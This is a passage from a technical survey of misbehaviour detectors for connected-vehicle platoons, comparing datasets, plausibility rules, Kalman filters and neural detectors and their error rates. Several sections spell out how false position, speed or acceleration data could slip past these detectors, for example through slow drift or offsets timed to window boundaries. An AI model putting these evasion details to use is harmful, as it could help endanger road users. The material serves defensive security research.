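| Position and speed | eventual stop | – |
| Copied or late data | replay from one neighbour, replay from random neighbours | delayed messages |
| Flooding | – | plain, random data, replayed data |
| Sybil | – | replay, false traffic jam, flooding with random data, flooding with replayed data |

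Franceschini and colleagues left out the Sybil attacks because digital signatures normally prevent them. The thesis gives a different reason for leaving out constant offsets. In VeReMi, an offset lasts for a vehicle's whole drive, but on the road it would start partway through. The reported position would then jump, and a network trained on random offsets should recognise the jump.

The argument is reasonable, but it depends on when the offset begins. Because the windows do not overlap, only one of them can contain the jump. For example, a car travelling at 25 m/s might send ten messages a second and start adding 10 m to its reported position at the third message of a window. It would then report 100.0, 102.5, 115.0, 117.5 and 120.0 m, and the jump of 12.5 m in a tenth of a second would stand out. If the offset begins with the first message of a window, all five positions contain the same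 error and the jump falls between two windows. If the starting time is random, this happens one time in five. Another receiver may divide the messages differently and catch the jump, but if none does, every later window from that sender looks genuine. The same is true if the offset began before the vehicle came within radio range. Overlapping windows would solve the first problem but require more computation.

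An attacker can also avoid the jump by making the reported position drift gradually. If it drifts forwards by 0.5 m per message, at ten messages a second, the differences are the same as those of a genuine car driving 5 m/s faster. The reported speed would expose the drift, but the subtraction has removed that speed from the input. The subtraction also cancels a constant error in the reported speed, as it does for position.

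Constant offsets matter for platoons that calculate their spacing from transmitted positions, as Consensus and the Brescia version of Ploeg do. If the car ahead in a Brescia platoon reported a position 16 m ahead of its true one, the follower would try to close the whole gap. Franceschini and colleagues did not simulate this attack.

### Other classifiers trained on VeReMi

Detectors trained on more of the VeReMi attacks get similar overall scores. Sathyan and colleagues' detector is a transformer, a network that compares all the messages in a sequence with one another instead of processing them in order. It has 1.7 million parameters and reached an accuracy of 93.69% across all 19 kinds of attack. It also detected 88% of the artificial sequences generated to resemble unknown attacks.

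*FAST-IDS* (S, Hari and colleagues, 2025) uses two networks. The first separates normal data from anomalies, with a recall of 92.79%, and the second assigns anomalies to one of the 19 kinds, with an accuracy of 97.82%. The second figure looks better than the Brescia result but covers only the assignment of anomalies to kinds. If the two networks' errors are independent, the system detects and correctly names about 91% of attacks.

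These figures do not show which detector is best, because the studies use different sets of attacks and prepare the data differently. Franceschini and colleagues reached 95.22% on eight kinds of misbehaviour, which did not include some of the hardest to detect.

A detector trained on all 19 kinds may also fail to recognise a constant offset in a new place. Sathyan and colleagues include the x and y positions among their nine inputs. A network that receives map coordinates can learn that a car reported 250 m to one side is no longer on a road, but this knowledge applies only to the streets in the training data. Franceschini and colleagues gave up this knowledge so that their detector could work on a motorway.

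*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* points out that most detectors also assume every value arrives. Its detector learns from rewards for correct decisions and penalties for errors, with a larger penalty for a missed attack than for a false alarm. With 20% of the values removed at random, it still had an F1 score of 0.88 for constant position attacks and 0.86 for random position attacks. The experiments include constant offsets, but they again use VeReMi data, so they do not show whether the detector could recognise an offset on unfamiliar roads.

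### Newer data, and what recordings leave out

Researchers have begun to address VeReMi's limits. *Improving internet of vehicles research* (Roy, Bhattacharjee and Krejcar, 2025) proposes a standard way of preparing the data, which take up about 7 GB and contain very unequal numbers of each kind of message. *MisbehaviorX* (2024) provides simulated messages from Boston traffic, so researchers can test a detector on a different city from the one it was trained on.

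The most direct replacement is VeReMi NextGen, which Hermann and colleagues published in June 2026. It simulates traffic on motorways and city streets in Ingolstadt, Germany, with normal, cautious and aggressive drivers. The training and test data come from separate areas, which prevents the overlap in the Brescia test. Each message already has a label, and an error counts as misbehaviour only if it exceeds a set threshold. The VeReMi project's overview page, *Datasets*, lists outdated traffic and the lack of a fixed split between training and test data among the faults of the earlier versions.

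NextGen contains 15 kinds of misbehaviour, and 20% of the vehicles are attackers. It drops constant and random positions, which the Brescia network almost never passed as genuine, but keeps constant offsets and replay. Two new kinds falsify the acceleration alone, which none of the 19 kinds in the extension does. This addition is important for Ploeg and PATH platoons, which act on transmitted accelerations. Hermann and colleagues found the attacks in NextGen harder to detect than those in the extension, so a detector that scores 95% on the extension would probably score lower on NextGen.

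Neither dataset can show what happens after an alarm. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, point out that both datasets leave the receivers' decisions out of the traffic simulation. Missing a false message in a recording has no effect on the messages that follow, whereas in a platoon the follower would already be braking or accelerating, which would change its own messages. An offline score also gives a missed window the same weight whether a collision is five seconds or half a second away.

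## Physical plausibility rules, alone and combined with the network

The network of Franceschini and colleagues receives only the differences between messages, so it cannot compare a reported speed with the distance covered. A plausibility rule can do this without training, because it is a fixed check of a message against the laws of motion or the range of the radio. Ghiro and colleagues ran a set of these rules alongside a smaller network and combined the results. They released the design as a preprint in July 2025 and published it in *Computer Communications* in 2026. On stored VeReMi messages, the rules alone raised many false alarms, while the combination raised almost none but still missed some replayed data.

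### Predicting the next message

The rules compare each message with the previous one from the same sender. Suppose the previous message gave a position p, a speed v and an acceleration a, and the next one follows Δt seconds later. If the acceleration stays the same, the new message should contain:

predicted speed = v + a × Δt

predicted position = p + v × Δt + ½ × a × Δt²

The speed error and the position error are the distances between these predictions and the values in the new message. The acceleration itself depends on what the driver or controller decides, so the rules do not predict it. They only check how fast it changes, a quantity called jerk:

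jerk = |a_new − a| / Δt

A fourth check looks at how far the sender claims to be from the receiver. Each check has two bounds:

| Check | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Jerk | 8 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Speed error | 10% of the predicted speed | 25% of the predicted speed |
| Position error | 20% of the expected displacement | 30% of the expected displacement |
| Reported distance from the receiver | 200 m | 220 m |

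The expected displacement is the average of the previous and predicted speeds, multiplied by Δt. A value below the lower bound L scores 0 (plausible), and a value above the upper bound U scores 1 (implausible). A value x between them scores (x − L) / (U − L). The preprint is inconsistent about whether 0 or 1 means plausible, but its verdict formula works only if 0 does.

That formula labels a message false if the average of the four scores is at least 1/4, so one complete failure is enough, as are several partial failures that add up to at least 1. For about 10% of the message pairs in VeReMi, the rules produce no result because the data imply something like an instant about-turn, usually after a long gap between messages. The network alone then classifies these pairs. An attacker might exploit this exemption by sending values that imply such a turn.

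The distance check is a substitute for a proper analysis of the radio signal, which is not possible with the extended VeReMi data. Ghiro and colleagues took 200 m as the outdoor range of the simulated radios and added a 10% margin. They call this a coarse approximation. The limit would not suit every dataset, because genuine messages in the original VeReMi have a range of up to 800 m (So, Petit and Starobinski, 2019, *Physical Layer Plausibility Checks for Misbehavior Detection in V2X Networks*).

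The check is also slow to detect a frozen position in a platoon. At 100 km/h, a follower needs about 8 s to get 220 m past its predecessor's reported position, but a Brescia platoon can crash within about a second.

### One pair of messages at 100 km/h

Suppose a platoon member drives at a steady 27.78 m/s and reports a position of 500.00 m. A tenth of a second later, it reports a position of 503.50 m, a speed of 27.80 m/s and an acceleration of 1.2 m/s². The rules predict a position of 502.78 m and a speed of 27.78 m/s.

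| Check | Value | Lower bound | Upper bound | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerk | 12 m/s³ | 8 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ | 0.33 |
| Speed error | 0.02 m/s | 2.8 m/s | 6.9 m/s | 0 |
| Position error | 0.72 m | 0.56 m | 0.83 m | 0.60 |
| Reported distance | 16 m | 200 m | 220 m | 0 |

The scores add up to 0.93, so the message narrowly passes as genuine. With a reported acceleration of 1.3 m/s², the total would be 1.02 and the rules would flag it.

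### Position bounds smaller than the positioning error

The position bounds in this example, 0.56 m and 0.83 m, are smaller than the 1 m positioning error that Kalogiannis and colleagues assumed, so an honest vehicle could fail the check.

How often it fails depends on how the errors behave. Suppose each reported position is wrong by a random amount between −1 and 1 m along the road, independently of the one before. The position error that the rules calculate is then the difference between two such amounts, and the probability that it exceeds x metres (for x up to 2) is:

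(2 − x)² / 4

| Speed and message rate | Expected displacement | Upper bound | Genuine messages above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h, 1 per second | 27.8 m | 8.3 m | 0% |
| 100 km/h, 10 per second | 2.8 m | 0.83 m | 34% |
| 50 km/h, 10 per second | 1.4 m | 0.42 m | 63% |

At one message a second, the rate in VeReMi, the rules' bound is far wider than the satellite positioning error. At the platoon rate of ten messages a second, the bound shrinks to a tenth but the error stays the same, so the rules alone would flag a third of all genuine messages at motorway speed. Ghiro and colleagues expect the rules to work better at the higher rate because a vehicle has less time to depart from the prediction, which is true, but the higher rate does not make satellite positioning more accurate.

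The 34% is probably too pessimistic, because real positioning errors tend to change slowly and much of the error cancels between two messages a tenth of a second apart. The preprint's platoon simulations cannot test this, because their listed settings include no positioning error. Recordings from real vehicles could test it, and Ghiro and colleagues ask manufacturers to provide them.

Widening the upper bound to 2 m would remove these false alarms, but it would also let an attacker shift its reported position by almost 2 m in every message, or nearly 20 m in a second, without failing the check. Any fixed bound on a single pair of messages involves this trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks.

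Comparing messages a second apart would ease the conflict, because a steady drift adds up over ten messages and a random error does not, but the detector would then need up to a second to react. Another option is to adjust the bounds to current conditions. Ghaleb, Maarof and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Aware Misbehavior Detection Scheme for Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks*, tracked how far the messages of all nearby vehicles strayed from predictions and flagged those that strayed unusually far. Compared with fixed thresholds, this reduced the false alarm rate by 73% and improved detection by 37%.

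### Slow drift

The rules base each prediction on the previous message, even if it was false, so they never measure the accumulated error. At 100 km/h and ten messages a second, a vehicle can shift its reported position forwards by 0.5 m per message and still score 0. After three seconds, the reported position is wrong by 15 m, which is about the gap the Ploeg controller keeps.

The drifting attacks of Kalogiannis and colleagues show which values the rules protect. Their attacker changes the false value in steps of 2.5 m, 0.5 m/s or 0.05 m/s²:

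- **Position.** A step of 2.5 m is three times the upper bound, so the rules would flag it at once. In the Stockholm simulations, this attack crashed only Consensus platoons.
- **Speed.** A step of 0.5 m/s is well within the speed bounds. The position check fails only when the reported speed is about 23% too low or 43% too high for the distance covered. At one step per message, that takes 1.3 s for a falling speed and 2.4 s for a rising one.
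- **Acceleration.** A step of 0.05 m/s² in a tenth of a second is a jerk of 0.5 m/s³, far below the bound. Even a false acceleration of −10 m/s² shifts the predicted speed by only 1 m/s, and the rules tolerate 2.8 m/s. They would never flag this attack, which crashed every PATH and Ploeg platoon.

The rules are therefore weakest on the one transmitted value that Ploeg uses. Much of this weakness comes from the speed bound, which does not get tighter when messages arrive more often. At ten messages a second, it allows an unexplained change in speed equivalent to accelerating at 28 m/s², nearly three times gravity. A bound that scaled with the time between messages would be easy to add.

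A plausibility check would not help against combined falsification. Kalogiannis and colleagues point out that such checks cannot detect a gradual change within plausible ranges. *Cooperative misbehavior detection algorithm* (Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with attackers who invent a realistic path, and proposes comparing messages with roadside sensor data.

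### Estimating the network's confidence

The network in the combined detector has about 39,000 parameters, an eighth as many as the first version. A new front layer detects patterns in adjacent rows, which let Ghiro and colleagues cut the LSTM layer from 256 units to 64 without losing accuracy. The input is still a window of five messages, but the windows now overlap, so the network gives a label after every message.

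Combining this label with the result of the rules requires an estimate of how reliable the label is. The detector gets this estimate using dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units, here 10% in each of two layers. Developers normally use dropout only in training, to stop a network from relying too heavily on a few units, but Ghiro and colleagues keep it on afterwards and run every window through the network ten times. Each pass switches off different units, so the outputs vary, and a large variation suggests that the label is uncertain.

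The detector averages the ten sets of outputs and picks the label with the highest average, m. It then uses Student's t-distribution, a standard tool for small samples, to calculate a confidence level c that the true average lies within 10% of m. The network's confidence is:

confidence = m × c

For example, if the ten outputs for "genuine" average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.10, c is about 0.98 and the confidence is 0.88. If they average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.30, c is 0.39 and the confidence is 0.19.

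This number rises when the ten passes agree. Ghiro and colleagues suggest reading it as the probability that the verdict is correct, but a network can be consistently wrong about data unlike anything in its training. The number also depends on how many passes are run, which is an adjustable setting according to the code documentation, ANS lab's *Hybrid (AI + Rule based) Misbehavior Detection System (MDS) for Plexe*. With more passes, c moves closer to 1 even without any new information about the message.

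### Combining the two verdicts

The rules also produce a confidence, which is lowest when the average score is exactly at the threshold of 1/4 and rises in a straight line on either side. It reaches 1 when the average falls to 1/8 or climbs to 5/8. If each check either passes or fails completely, the results are:

| Failed checks | Average score | Verdict of the rules | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
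| 0 of 4 | 0 | genuine | 1 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | false | 0.25 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | false | 0.75 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | false | 1 |

The detector then calculates:

D = C_rules × (2V_rules − 1) + C_network × (2V_network − 1)

V is 1 for a false message and 0 for a genuine one, and C is the confidence. Each bracket therefore equals +1 or −1. The detector raises the alarm if D is zero or more, so when its two halves disagree, it follows the one with the higher confidence.

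Suppose positioning noise makes an honest message fail the position check, and the rules label it false with a confidence of 0.25. If the network labels it genuine with a confidence of 0.88, D is 0.25 − 0.88 = −0.63 and there is no alarm. The combination can prevent many of the false alarms that the narrow position bounds would cause, provided the noise does not make the network misclassify the messages too.

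The same arithmetic makes a false message harder to detect when it breaks only one rule. A frozen position with a true speed fails only the position check, so the network can easily override the rules. A message that passes every check gets a confidence of 1 from the rules, and the network can flag it only if its own confidence also reaches 1. ANS lab's *Misbehavior Detection System (MDS) for Plexe*, a short summary by the same group, describes a decider that lets either method trigger an alarm, but the published formula does not work that way.

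### Offline results

Ghiro and colleagues tested the rules, the new network and the combination on VeReMi. The network alone and the combination each catch about 99% of false messages, averaged equally over the eight kinds.

| Detector | Genuine messages flagged | False messages caught | Replay from one neighbour passed as genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 9.5% | 86.4% | – |
| Network alone | 1.0% | about 99% | 6.3% |
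| Combined | under 0.05% | about 99% | 6.2% |

The rules do badly on genuine messages partly because they have to predict a full second ahead. If a car at 10 m/s starts braking at 4 m/s² just after it sends a message, its next message gives a speed of 6 m/s instead of the predicted 10 m/s. The rules flag this 40% error even though the message is genuine. SUMO also lets a car turn through 90° in one 0.1 s step, which no real car can do. Ghiro and colleagues blame these two features of the data for most of the remaining errors on genuine messages.

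Combining the rules with the network mainly reduces false alarms. The share of missed attacks changes by at most 0.2 percentage points for any kind of attack. The published confusion matrix for the combination probably counts any alarm on a false message as correct. It shows no constant positions mistaken for eventual stops, whereas the network alone makes this mistake for 13.8% of constant positions. The rules cannot have corrected these labels, because they do not identify the kind of misbehaviour.

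The drop in false alarms matters in a platoon because, at ten labels a second, a rate of 1.0% means a false alarm about every 10 s for each sender. The published rate of 0.0% is rounded to one decimal place, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to just under 0.05%. The top of that range would mean a false alarm about every 200 s for each sender, still far too many if each one broke up the platoon. The documentation describes a test on a chosen fraction of VeReMi but doesn't mention keeping the test vehicles out of training, so the result could also look better than it would for new vehicles.

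The combination catches as many replayed messages as the network alone, which is harder to explain. Replayed data mostly obey the laws of motion, so the rules should usually label them genuine with high confidence and overrule the network. Perhaps most replayed messages in VeReMi break some rule, or the network's confidence often rounds to 1, or the code differs from the formula. The group has released the code, so other researchers could check.

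### What each method contributes

Rules need no training data, so they cannot overfit to one city or simulator. They are also quick to calculate, and Ghaleb and colleagues add that, unlike voting schemes, they do not require most nearby vehicles to be honest. Colluding attackers therefore gain no advantage by outnumbering the honest vehicles.

An alarm raised by a rule also comes with a reason. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026), a specification from the European telecommunications standards body, sets out how vehicles report misbehaviour to a central authority. A report must include the suspicious message and name the check it failed, so that the authority can verify the claim. The authority can easily verify "change of position inconsistent with speed" from two messages, but it cannot as easily verify a label from a network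 with 39,000 adjustable numbers, although it could run the same network again. All four rules have counterparts in ETSI's list of example checks, and according to the specification, machine-learning detectors are expected to follow.

Someone has to think of every rule and choose its bounds, which is why ANS lab describes rules as brittle against new attacks. A network can learn to combine weak clues from five messages that no single rule would catch. In the VeReMi test, it missed far fewer attacks than the rules and raised fewer false alarms. However, the comparison favours the network because it trained on the same eight kinds of misbehaviour and the same simulated traffic as in the test, an advantage it would not have on a new road or against a new attack.

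### Radio measurements against replay

An attacker can copy another vehicle's position, but the radio signal still comes from the attacker's own vehicle. A receiver could therefore compare the signal with the position in the message.

So and colleagues checked claimed positions against signal strength, which falls with distance. They grouped genuine messages from the original VeReMi by distance in 1 m steps and calculated the normal range of signal strengths for each group. They treated a message as suspicious if its signal strength was outside the range for its claimed distance. Their best check detected 83.73% of attacks with a precision of 95.91%, while earlier classifiers that used only message content had detected 61% and 65%. The test covered the five types of false position in the original dataset, including the constant offset, but not replay.

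At platoon distances, signal strength gives only a rough check on a claimed position. On an open road, doubling the distance cuts the received power to a quarter, so a follower might distinguish a car 20 m away from one 40 m away. It could not reliably detect an offset of 3 m, which changes the power by only about a quarter. Ghaleb and colleagues consider signal strength unreliable in traffic because obstacles and interference also change it. An attacker who controls the radio's power could adjust the strength to match the false position.

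The direction of a signal may be more useful than its strength. Suppose the car ahead of a follower sends data copied from the car behind the follower. Both cars are about the same distance from the follower, so the signal strength fits the reported position, but the signal arrives from the front when the reported position is at the back. An antenna that measures the angle of arrival could detect this mismatch from a single message. The Doppler shift, a small change in frequency that reveals relative speed, would help less because the cars in a platoon drive at nearly the same speed.

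ETSI's example checks include signal strength, angle of arrival and Doppler shift. Ghiro and colleagues say replay attacks still go undetected most likely because their data lacks radio measurements. Testing that explanation would require a dataset that records the strength and direction of every signal and includes replay attacks between vehicles as close together as those in a platoon.

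## Detectors trained on platoon driving, including joins and exits

The Brescia networks were trained on city traffic without platoons. A detector built for platoons can also use the platoon's intended spacing and the follower's own radar. Detection is difficult when a car joins or leaves, because the platoon then departs from its normal spacing, and false messages can cause very similar movements. For example, with 5 m gaps and cars 4 m long, a car that joins in the middle needs an opening of 5 + 4 + 5 = 14 m, so the car behind the opening has to drop back by 9 m and all the cars behind it have to slow down too.

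### A Kalman filter that mistakes joins for attacks

Iorio, Risso and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Injection Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, designed a detector around a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from imperfect measurements. When a message arrives, the filter predicts the sender's position and speed with the same equations as the plausibility rules. It then corrects the prediction by part of the error. In simplified form:

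new estimate = prediction + K × (received value − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how large the prediction and measurement errors usually are. If the filter predicts a position of 502.78 m, the message gives 503.50 m and K is 0.2, the new estimate is 502.92 m.

Unlike a plausibility rule's prediction, the filter's estimate depends on all earlier messages, which helps it detect slow drift. If the reported speed creeps upwards while the reported acceleration stays at zero, the filter predicts a constant speed, so its estimate lags behind the reported speed.

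The detector makes seven comparisons. Two compare the gap with the one the platoon should keep, one using the filter's estimate and the other using the radar. Two more compare the messages with the filter's estimates, and three compare the radar's distance and relative speed with the messages or the estimates. The detector raises an alarm if any comparison fails for more than a second.

Iorio and colleagues tested it in 1,000 simulated runs of 90 s each. The leader accelerated and braked at random, and at a random moment it began sending values that drifted slowly from the true ones.

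| False data from the leader | Detected without radar | Detected with radar | Average time to the alarm, with radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 99.8% | 100% | 1.75 s |
| Speed | 99.8% | 100% | 2.81 s |
| Acceleration | 99.8% | 100% | 3.79 s |
| All three, not matching | 99.8% | 100% | 1.75 s |
| Combined falsification | 4.4% | 100% | 3.90 s |

Without radar, the detector misses nearly all combined falsification, because the false values are consistent with one another and the filter predicts them correctly. With radar, the car directly behind the sender can detect it. For example, a leader might report braking at 2 m/s² while driving at a steady speed. The error in its reported speed then grows by 0.2 m/s with every message, and the allowed difference from the radar measurement is only about 0.3 m/s. The comparison fails within 0.2 to 0.6 s, depending on whether the detector averages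 the last ten values, and the alarm follows 1 s later. Cars further back would need a warning from the car directly behind the leader.

The detector raised a false alarm in 0.6% of the attack-free runs with radar, or about once in four hours of driving, and in 1.2% of those without radar. Removing the radar checks cannot add alarms in the same run, so the difference is probably due to chance, and both figures come from only a handful of runs.

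None of these runs included a join or an exit. When Kalogiannis and colleagues added the same detector to their simulations in 2022, it flagged harmless joins and exits as attacks in every manoeuvre scenario. During a join, the car behind the opening flagged the car in front of it, then the next car back did the same.

The radar spacing check allows the gap to differ from its intended value by 25%, or 1.25 m in a platoon with 5 m gaps. A join needs a 14 m opening, so it inevitably fails the check long before the opening is wide enough.

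The other five comparisons do not use the intended gap. A simple fix would be to change the intended gap when the leader announces a join. The leader already makes this announcement in the Stockholm group's joining procedure. Kalogiannis and colleagues do not report trying this fix, so their result does not rule out Kalman filters for manoeuvres in general. However, a compromised leader could loosen the check by announcing a join that nobody had requested.

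### A separate model for each manoeuvre

Kalogiannis and colleagues instead built a detector that learns what harmless joins and exits look like. It uses hidden Markov models, which describe a process as a series of stages that can't be observed directly, but that each tend to produce certain measurements. In a join, for example, one stage might be opening the gap and another waiting for the new car. The model contains the probability of moving from each stage to every other one, and the range of measurements to expect in each stage.

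The measurements here are the distance and the speed difference between a car and the one in front. The researchers trained 48 models, with separate ones for steady driving, joins and exits for each of four controllers at each of four speeds. All the training data came from runs without attacks.

While driving, the detector takes the measurements from the last second and calculates their likelihood under each of the three models for the current controller and speed. It compares this with the likelihood of the harmless data from which the model learned:

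score = log L(recent measurements) − log L(training measurements)

If the two likelihoods are close for one of the models, the car is probably in that manoeuvre and nothing is wrong. If they differ by more than a set threshold for all three models, the detector raises an alarm.

The best version reached an F1 score of about 87%, with a precision of 88% and a recall of 86%. It was 3 points better than a version that instead used the Hellinger distance to measure the difference between the two sets of data. The researchers also tried identifying the manoeuvre first and then looking for an attack. One such version, which used likelihoods for both steps, performed poorly.

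The method also caught nearly all combined falsification attacks in which the leader of a PATH platoon sent false positions, with a false positive rate of 1%, both in steady driving and during exits.

The models learn only from harmless driving, so they do not depend on a list of known attacks, although the researchers used attacks to choose the threshold. The main drawback is the number of models, which cover 100 and 150 km/h but not 120 km/h. Each was trained on very little simulated driving.

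### Transformers trained on attacked platoons

The Stockholm group trained its later detectors on both harmless and attacked driving. Li and colleagues presented AttentionGuard in May 2025, and Kalogiannis and colleagues presented AIMformer in December 2025. Both detectors are transformers, and both use simulated platoons of up to seven cars, with the same four controllers and nine kinds of false data as the group's earlier attack simulations.

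AttentionGuard receives seven numbers from a vehicle ten times a second: its distance from the car in front, the difference in speed, its own speed and acceleration, the acceleration its controller requests, and its x and y position. The detector does not examine the messages the vehicle receives.

To label the data, Li and colleagues paired each attacked run with an attack-free run that used the same random seed. The two runs are identical until the attack affects a vehicle's controller. After that, the vehicle moves differently in the two runs, and the program labels those time steps as an attack. The label therefore means that an attack has changed this vehicle's motion. If a compromised member sends false positions to a PATH platoon, which ignores them, every time step counts as genuine, and a detector that raises no alarm gets a perfect score.

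#### Self-attention over one second of driving

Both detectors examine windows of ten steps, or one second. For each step, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query of one step by the keys of all ten and turns the results into weights:

weights = softmax(query × keys / √d)

Here d is the length of each list, and softmax converts any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for the step is the weighted average of the values. This calculation is called self-attention, and training determines which steps get large weights. A network could learn, for example, to compare a car's braking now with its gap half a second earlier.

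AIMformer runs two of these calculations in parallel and repeats them in four successive blocks. It labels every step in the window. The published formulas define a mask that would hide later steps from earlier ones but don't apply it, so the network can use the nine later steps when it labels the first. A detector on the road has to label the newest step, before any later steps are available, so its accuracy on that step could be lower than the published average.

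AttentionGuard's general model had an F1 score of 0.89 when a new window started after every message, and 0.91 when one started after every ten messages. Waiting the full second that ten messages take therefore improves the score very little.

#### Cars that arrive late

Self-attention treats the ten steps as a set with no order. Transformers therefore add a pattern of sine and cosine values to each step, which encodes its place in the sequence. A car that joins a platoon starts its data series later than the others, so AIMformer shifts the count:

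position in the trip = step in the car's own series + offset

If a car enters the simulation after 40 s, its offset is 400 steps, and its first step gets the same pattern that the other cars get at step 400. A second mask makes the network ignore steps for which a car has no data.

In the 2022 simulations, Kalogiannis and colleagues started each attack at a fixed point in the manoeuvre, and each run lasted only two minutes. A network that receives the time since the start of the trip may therefore partly learn when attacks usually begin, instead of how to recognise false messages. AttentionGuard's position inputs could have the same effect, because a car's position on a straight road indicates how long it has been driving. Random starting times, which Iorio and colleagues used, would remove the timing clue.

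#### Making false alarms expensive

During training, a network adjusts itself to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The usual loss for a yes-or-no question is:

loss = −log p if the step is an attack, and −log (1 − p) if it is genuine

where p is the network's estimate of the probability of an attack. Li and colleagues multiplied the loss on attack steps by about 3.3, because there were about 3.3 genuine steps for each attack step. That makes missed attacks costly, and AttentionGuard's general model does miss few of them, but about one in three of its alarms is false.

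For AIMformer, Kalogiannis and colleagues changed the weights in favour of fewer false alarms:

loss = usual loss × w₁ × w₂

The factor w₁ is 1.7 if the step is genuine and p is above 0.6, and 1 otherwise. The factor w₂ is 0.6 if the step is an attack, and 1 otherwise. The researchers chose all three numbers by trying several values of each. The table shows the penalties for three mistakes or near-mistakes under both schemes.

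| True label | Estimate p | Loss in AttentionGuard | Loss in AIMformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.90 | 2.30 | 3.91 |
| Genuine | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Attack | 0.10 | 7.60 | 1.38 |

AttentionGuard penalizes a confident miss 3.3 times as heavily as an equally confident false alarm, whereas AIMformer penalizes the false alarm 2.8 times as heavily as the miss. Which weighting is better depends on what a vehicle does after an alarm, and Kalogiannis and colleagues say the effect of false alarms on platoon operations remains unexplored.

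### AIMformer's accuracy by controller

AIMformer can apply self-attention in two ways. The first compares only steps from the same car, so a car can run the detector with its own data. The second compares steps from all the cars, up to 70 steps per window instead of ten. The network can then detect, for instance, that one car is braking while those ahead of it are not.

| Controller | F1, each car read separately | F1, whole platoon read together |
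|---|---|---|
| PATH | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Ploeg | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Consensus | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Flatbed | 0.89 | 0.93 |

These scores are much higher than the hidden Markov detector's 0.87, but they cover genuine steps as well as attacks. For PATH, the published precision of 0.89 and recall of 0.81 give an F1 score of 0.85, whereas the published score is 0.96. The higher figure matches an average of the F1 scores for attack steps and genuine steps, weighted by the number of each, as in AttentionGuard's results. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.86 for Ploeg on this average, because fewer than a tenth of the test steps are attacks.

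The next table gives the figures for attack steps when AIMformer processes each car's data separately. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Controller | Attack steps in the test data | Precision | Recall | F1 for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATH | 12.7% | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Ploeg | 9.6% | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Consensus | 15.4% | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
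| Flatbed | 19.8% | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

AttentionGuard scored 0.78 by the same measure over all controllers, so AIMformer is not clearly better when it processes each car separately. The comparison slightly favours AttentionGuard, because attacks made up 22% of its test steps and precision is easier to achieve when attacks are common. AIMformer's false alarm rate varies widely between controllers, at about 1.5% of genuine steps in PATH platoons and about 11% in Consensus platoons.

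Analyzing data from the whole platoon together mainly reduces false alarms, raising precision to about 0.95. The detector probably misses many attack steps in Flatbed platoons, where a weighted score of 0.93 and a precision of 0.95 correspond to a recall of about 0.7.

Kalogiannis and colleagues write that AIMformer consistently outperforms seven older kinds of network, but their results include exceptions. For the second car in a Consensus platoon, a GRU, which is a simplified LSTM, had a weighted F1 score of 0.94 against AIMformer's 0.87. The GRU raised almost no false alarms but caught only 62% of the attack steps, compared with AIMformer's 93%. For six of the seven older networks, the whole-platoon results are identical to those for the joining car, for every controller and measure. This looks like a copying error, so the whole-platoon comparison with these networks is unreliable.

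### Why a car's place in the platoon matters

The attacker in these simulations is always the leader or the third car. An attack by the third car affects the cars behind it, so the second and third cars move abnormally only when the leader attacks. A general model trained on all the cars tends to overestimate how often attacks affect these two. In AttentionGuard, the second and third cars have the lowest scores. In AIMformer, their precision in Consensus platoons is 0.45 and 0.41, so more than half of the alarms for each car are false.

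In Flatbed platoons, AIMformer misses 44% of the attack steps for the last of the original six cars. A disturbance that has passed through several cars can be hard to distinguish from ordinary speed changes.

One solution is to train a separate model for each position. Li and colleagues found that this raised the second car's weighted F1 score from 0.85 to 0.90 when the detector gave a label after every message. However, each car then needs a model for every position it might occupy, and the platoon cannot have more cars than there are models. If a car leaves from the middle, every car behind it has to switch models.

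The joining car is especially important because it can still abandon the manoeuvre. AttentionGuard's model for this car detected 97% of the attack steps, and 78% of its alarms were correct. Li and colleagues conclude that a joining car could recognise an attack immediately and stay out of the platoon. This is less certain because the simulated attacker waits until the opening is at its widest, just before the car moves in. In PATH platoons, AIMformer's general model detected only 65% of the attack steps for the joining car, although 91% of its alarms were correct.

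### Judging messages or judging their effects

The Brescia classifiers analyse the messages a vehicle sends, while the Stockholm detectors analyse how the receiving vehicles move. This difference matters more than the choice between an LSTM and a transformer because it determines which attacks a detector can recognise.

Detectors that judge messages by their effects on other vehicles have a clear advantage against combined falsification, which a classifier that reads only the sender's messages may miss. The attack can cause a collision only by making another vehicle accelerate or brake wrongly, and that vehicle's own sensors record this. The same applies to gradual drift and to a constant offset, which the Brescia network cannot detect.

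The disadvantage is that the vehicle has to move wrongly before the detector can notice anything. In a platoon with 5 m gaps, that movement uses up part of a small safety margin. A message classifier can in principle raise an alarm before the controller has noticeably changed the vehicle's speed.

A detector that relies on effects also misses false data that do no harm at the time. Suppose a member of a Flatbed platoon reports a false position. The controller does not use it, so no car moves differently and there is no effect to detect. The false position becomes dangerous when another car tries to join behind this member. A message classifier or a radar check could have exposed the member before then.

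Harmless events can produce unusual movements too. The only such events in the simulations are joins, exits and gentle speed changes by the leader. A real platoon also brakes for obstacles and slows on hills, and a loaded truck accelerates more slowly than an empty one. The two transformers were not trained on examples of such driving labelled "genuine", so their false alarm rates could be much higher on a real road.

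#### Finding the culprit

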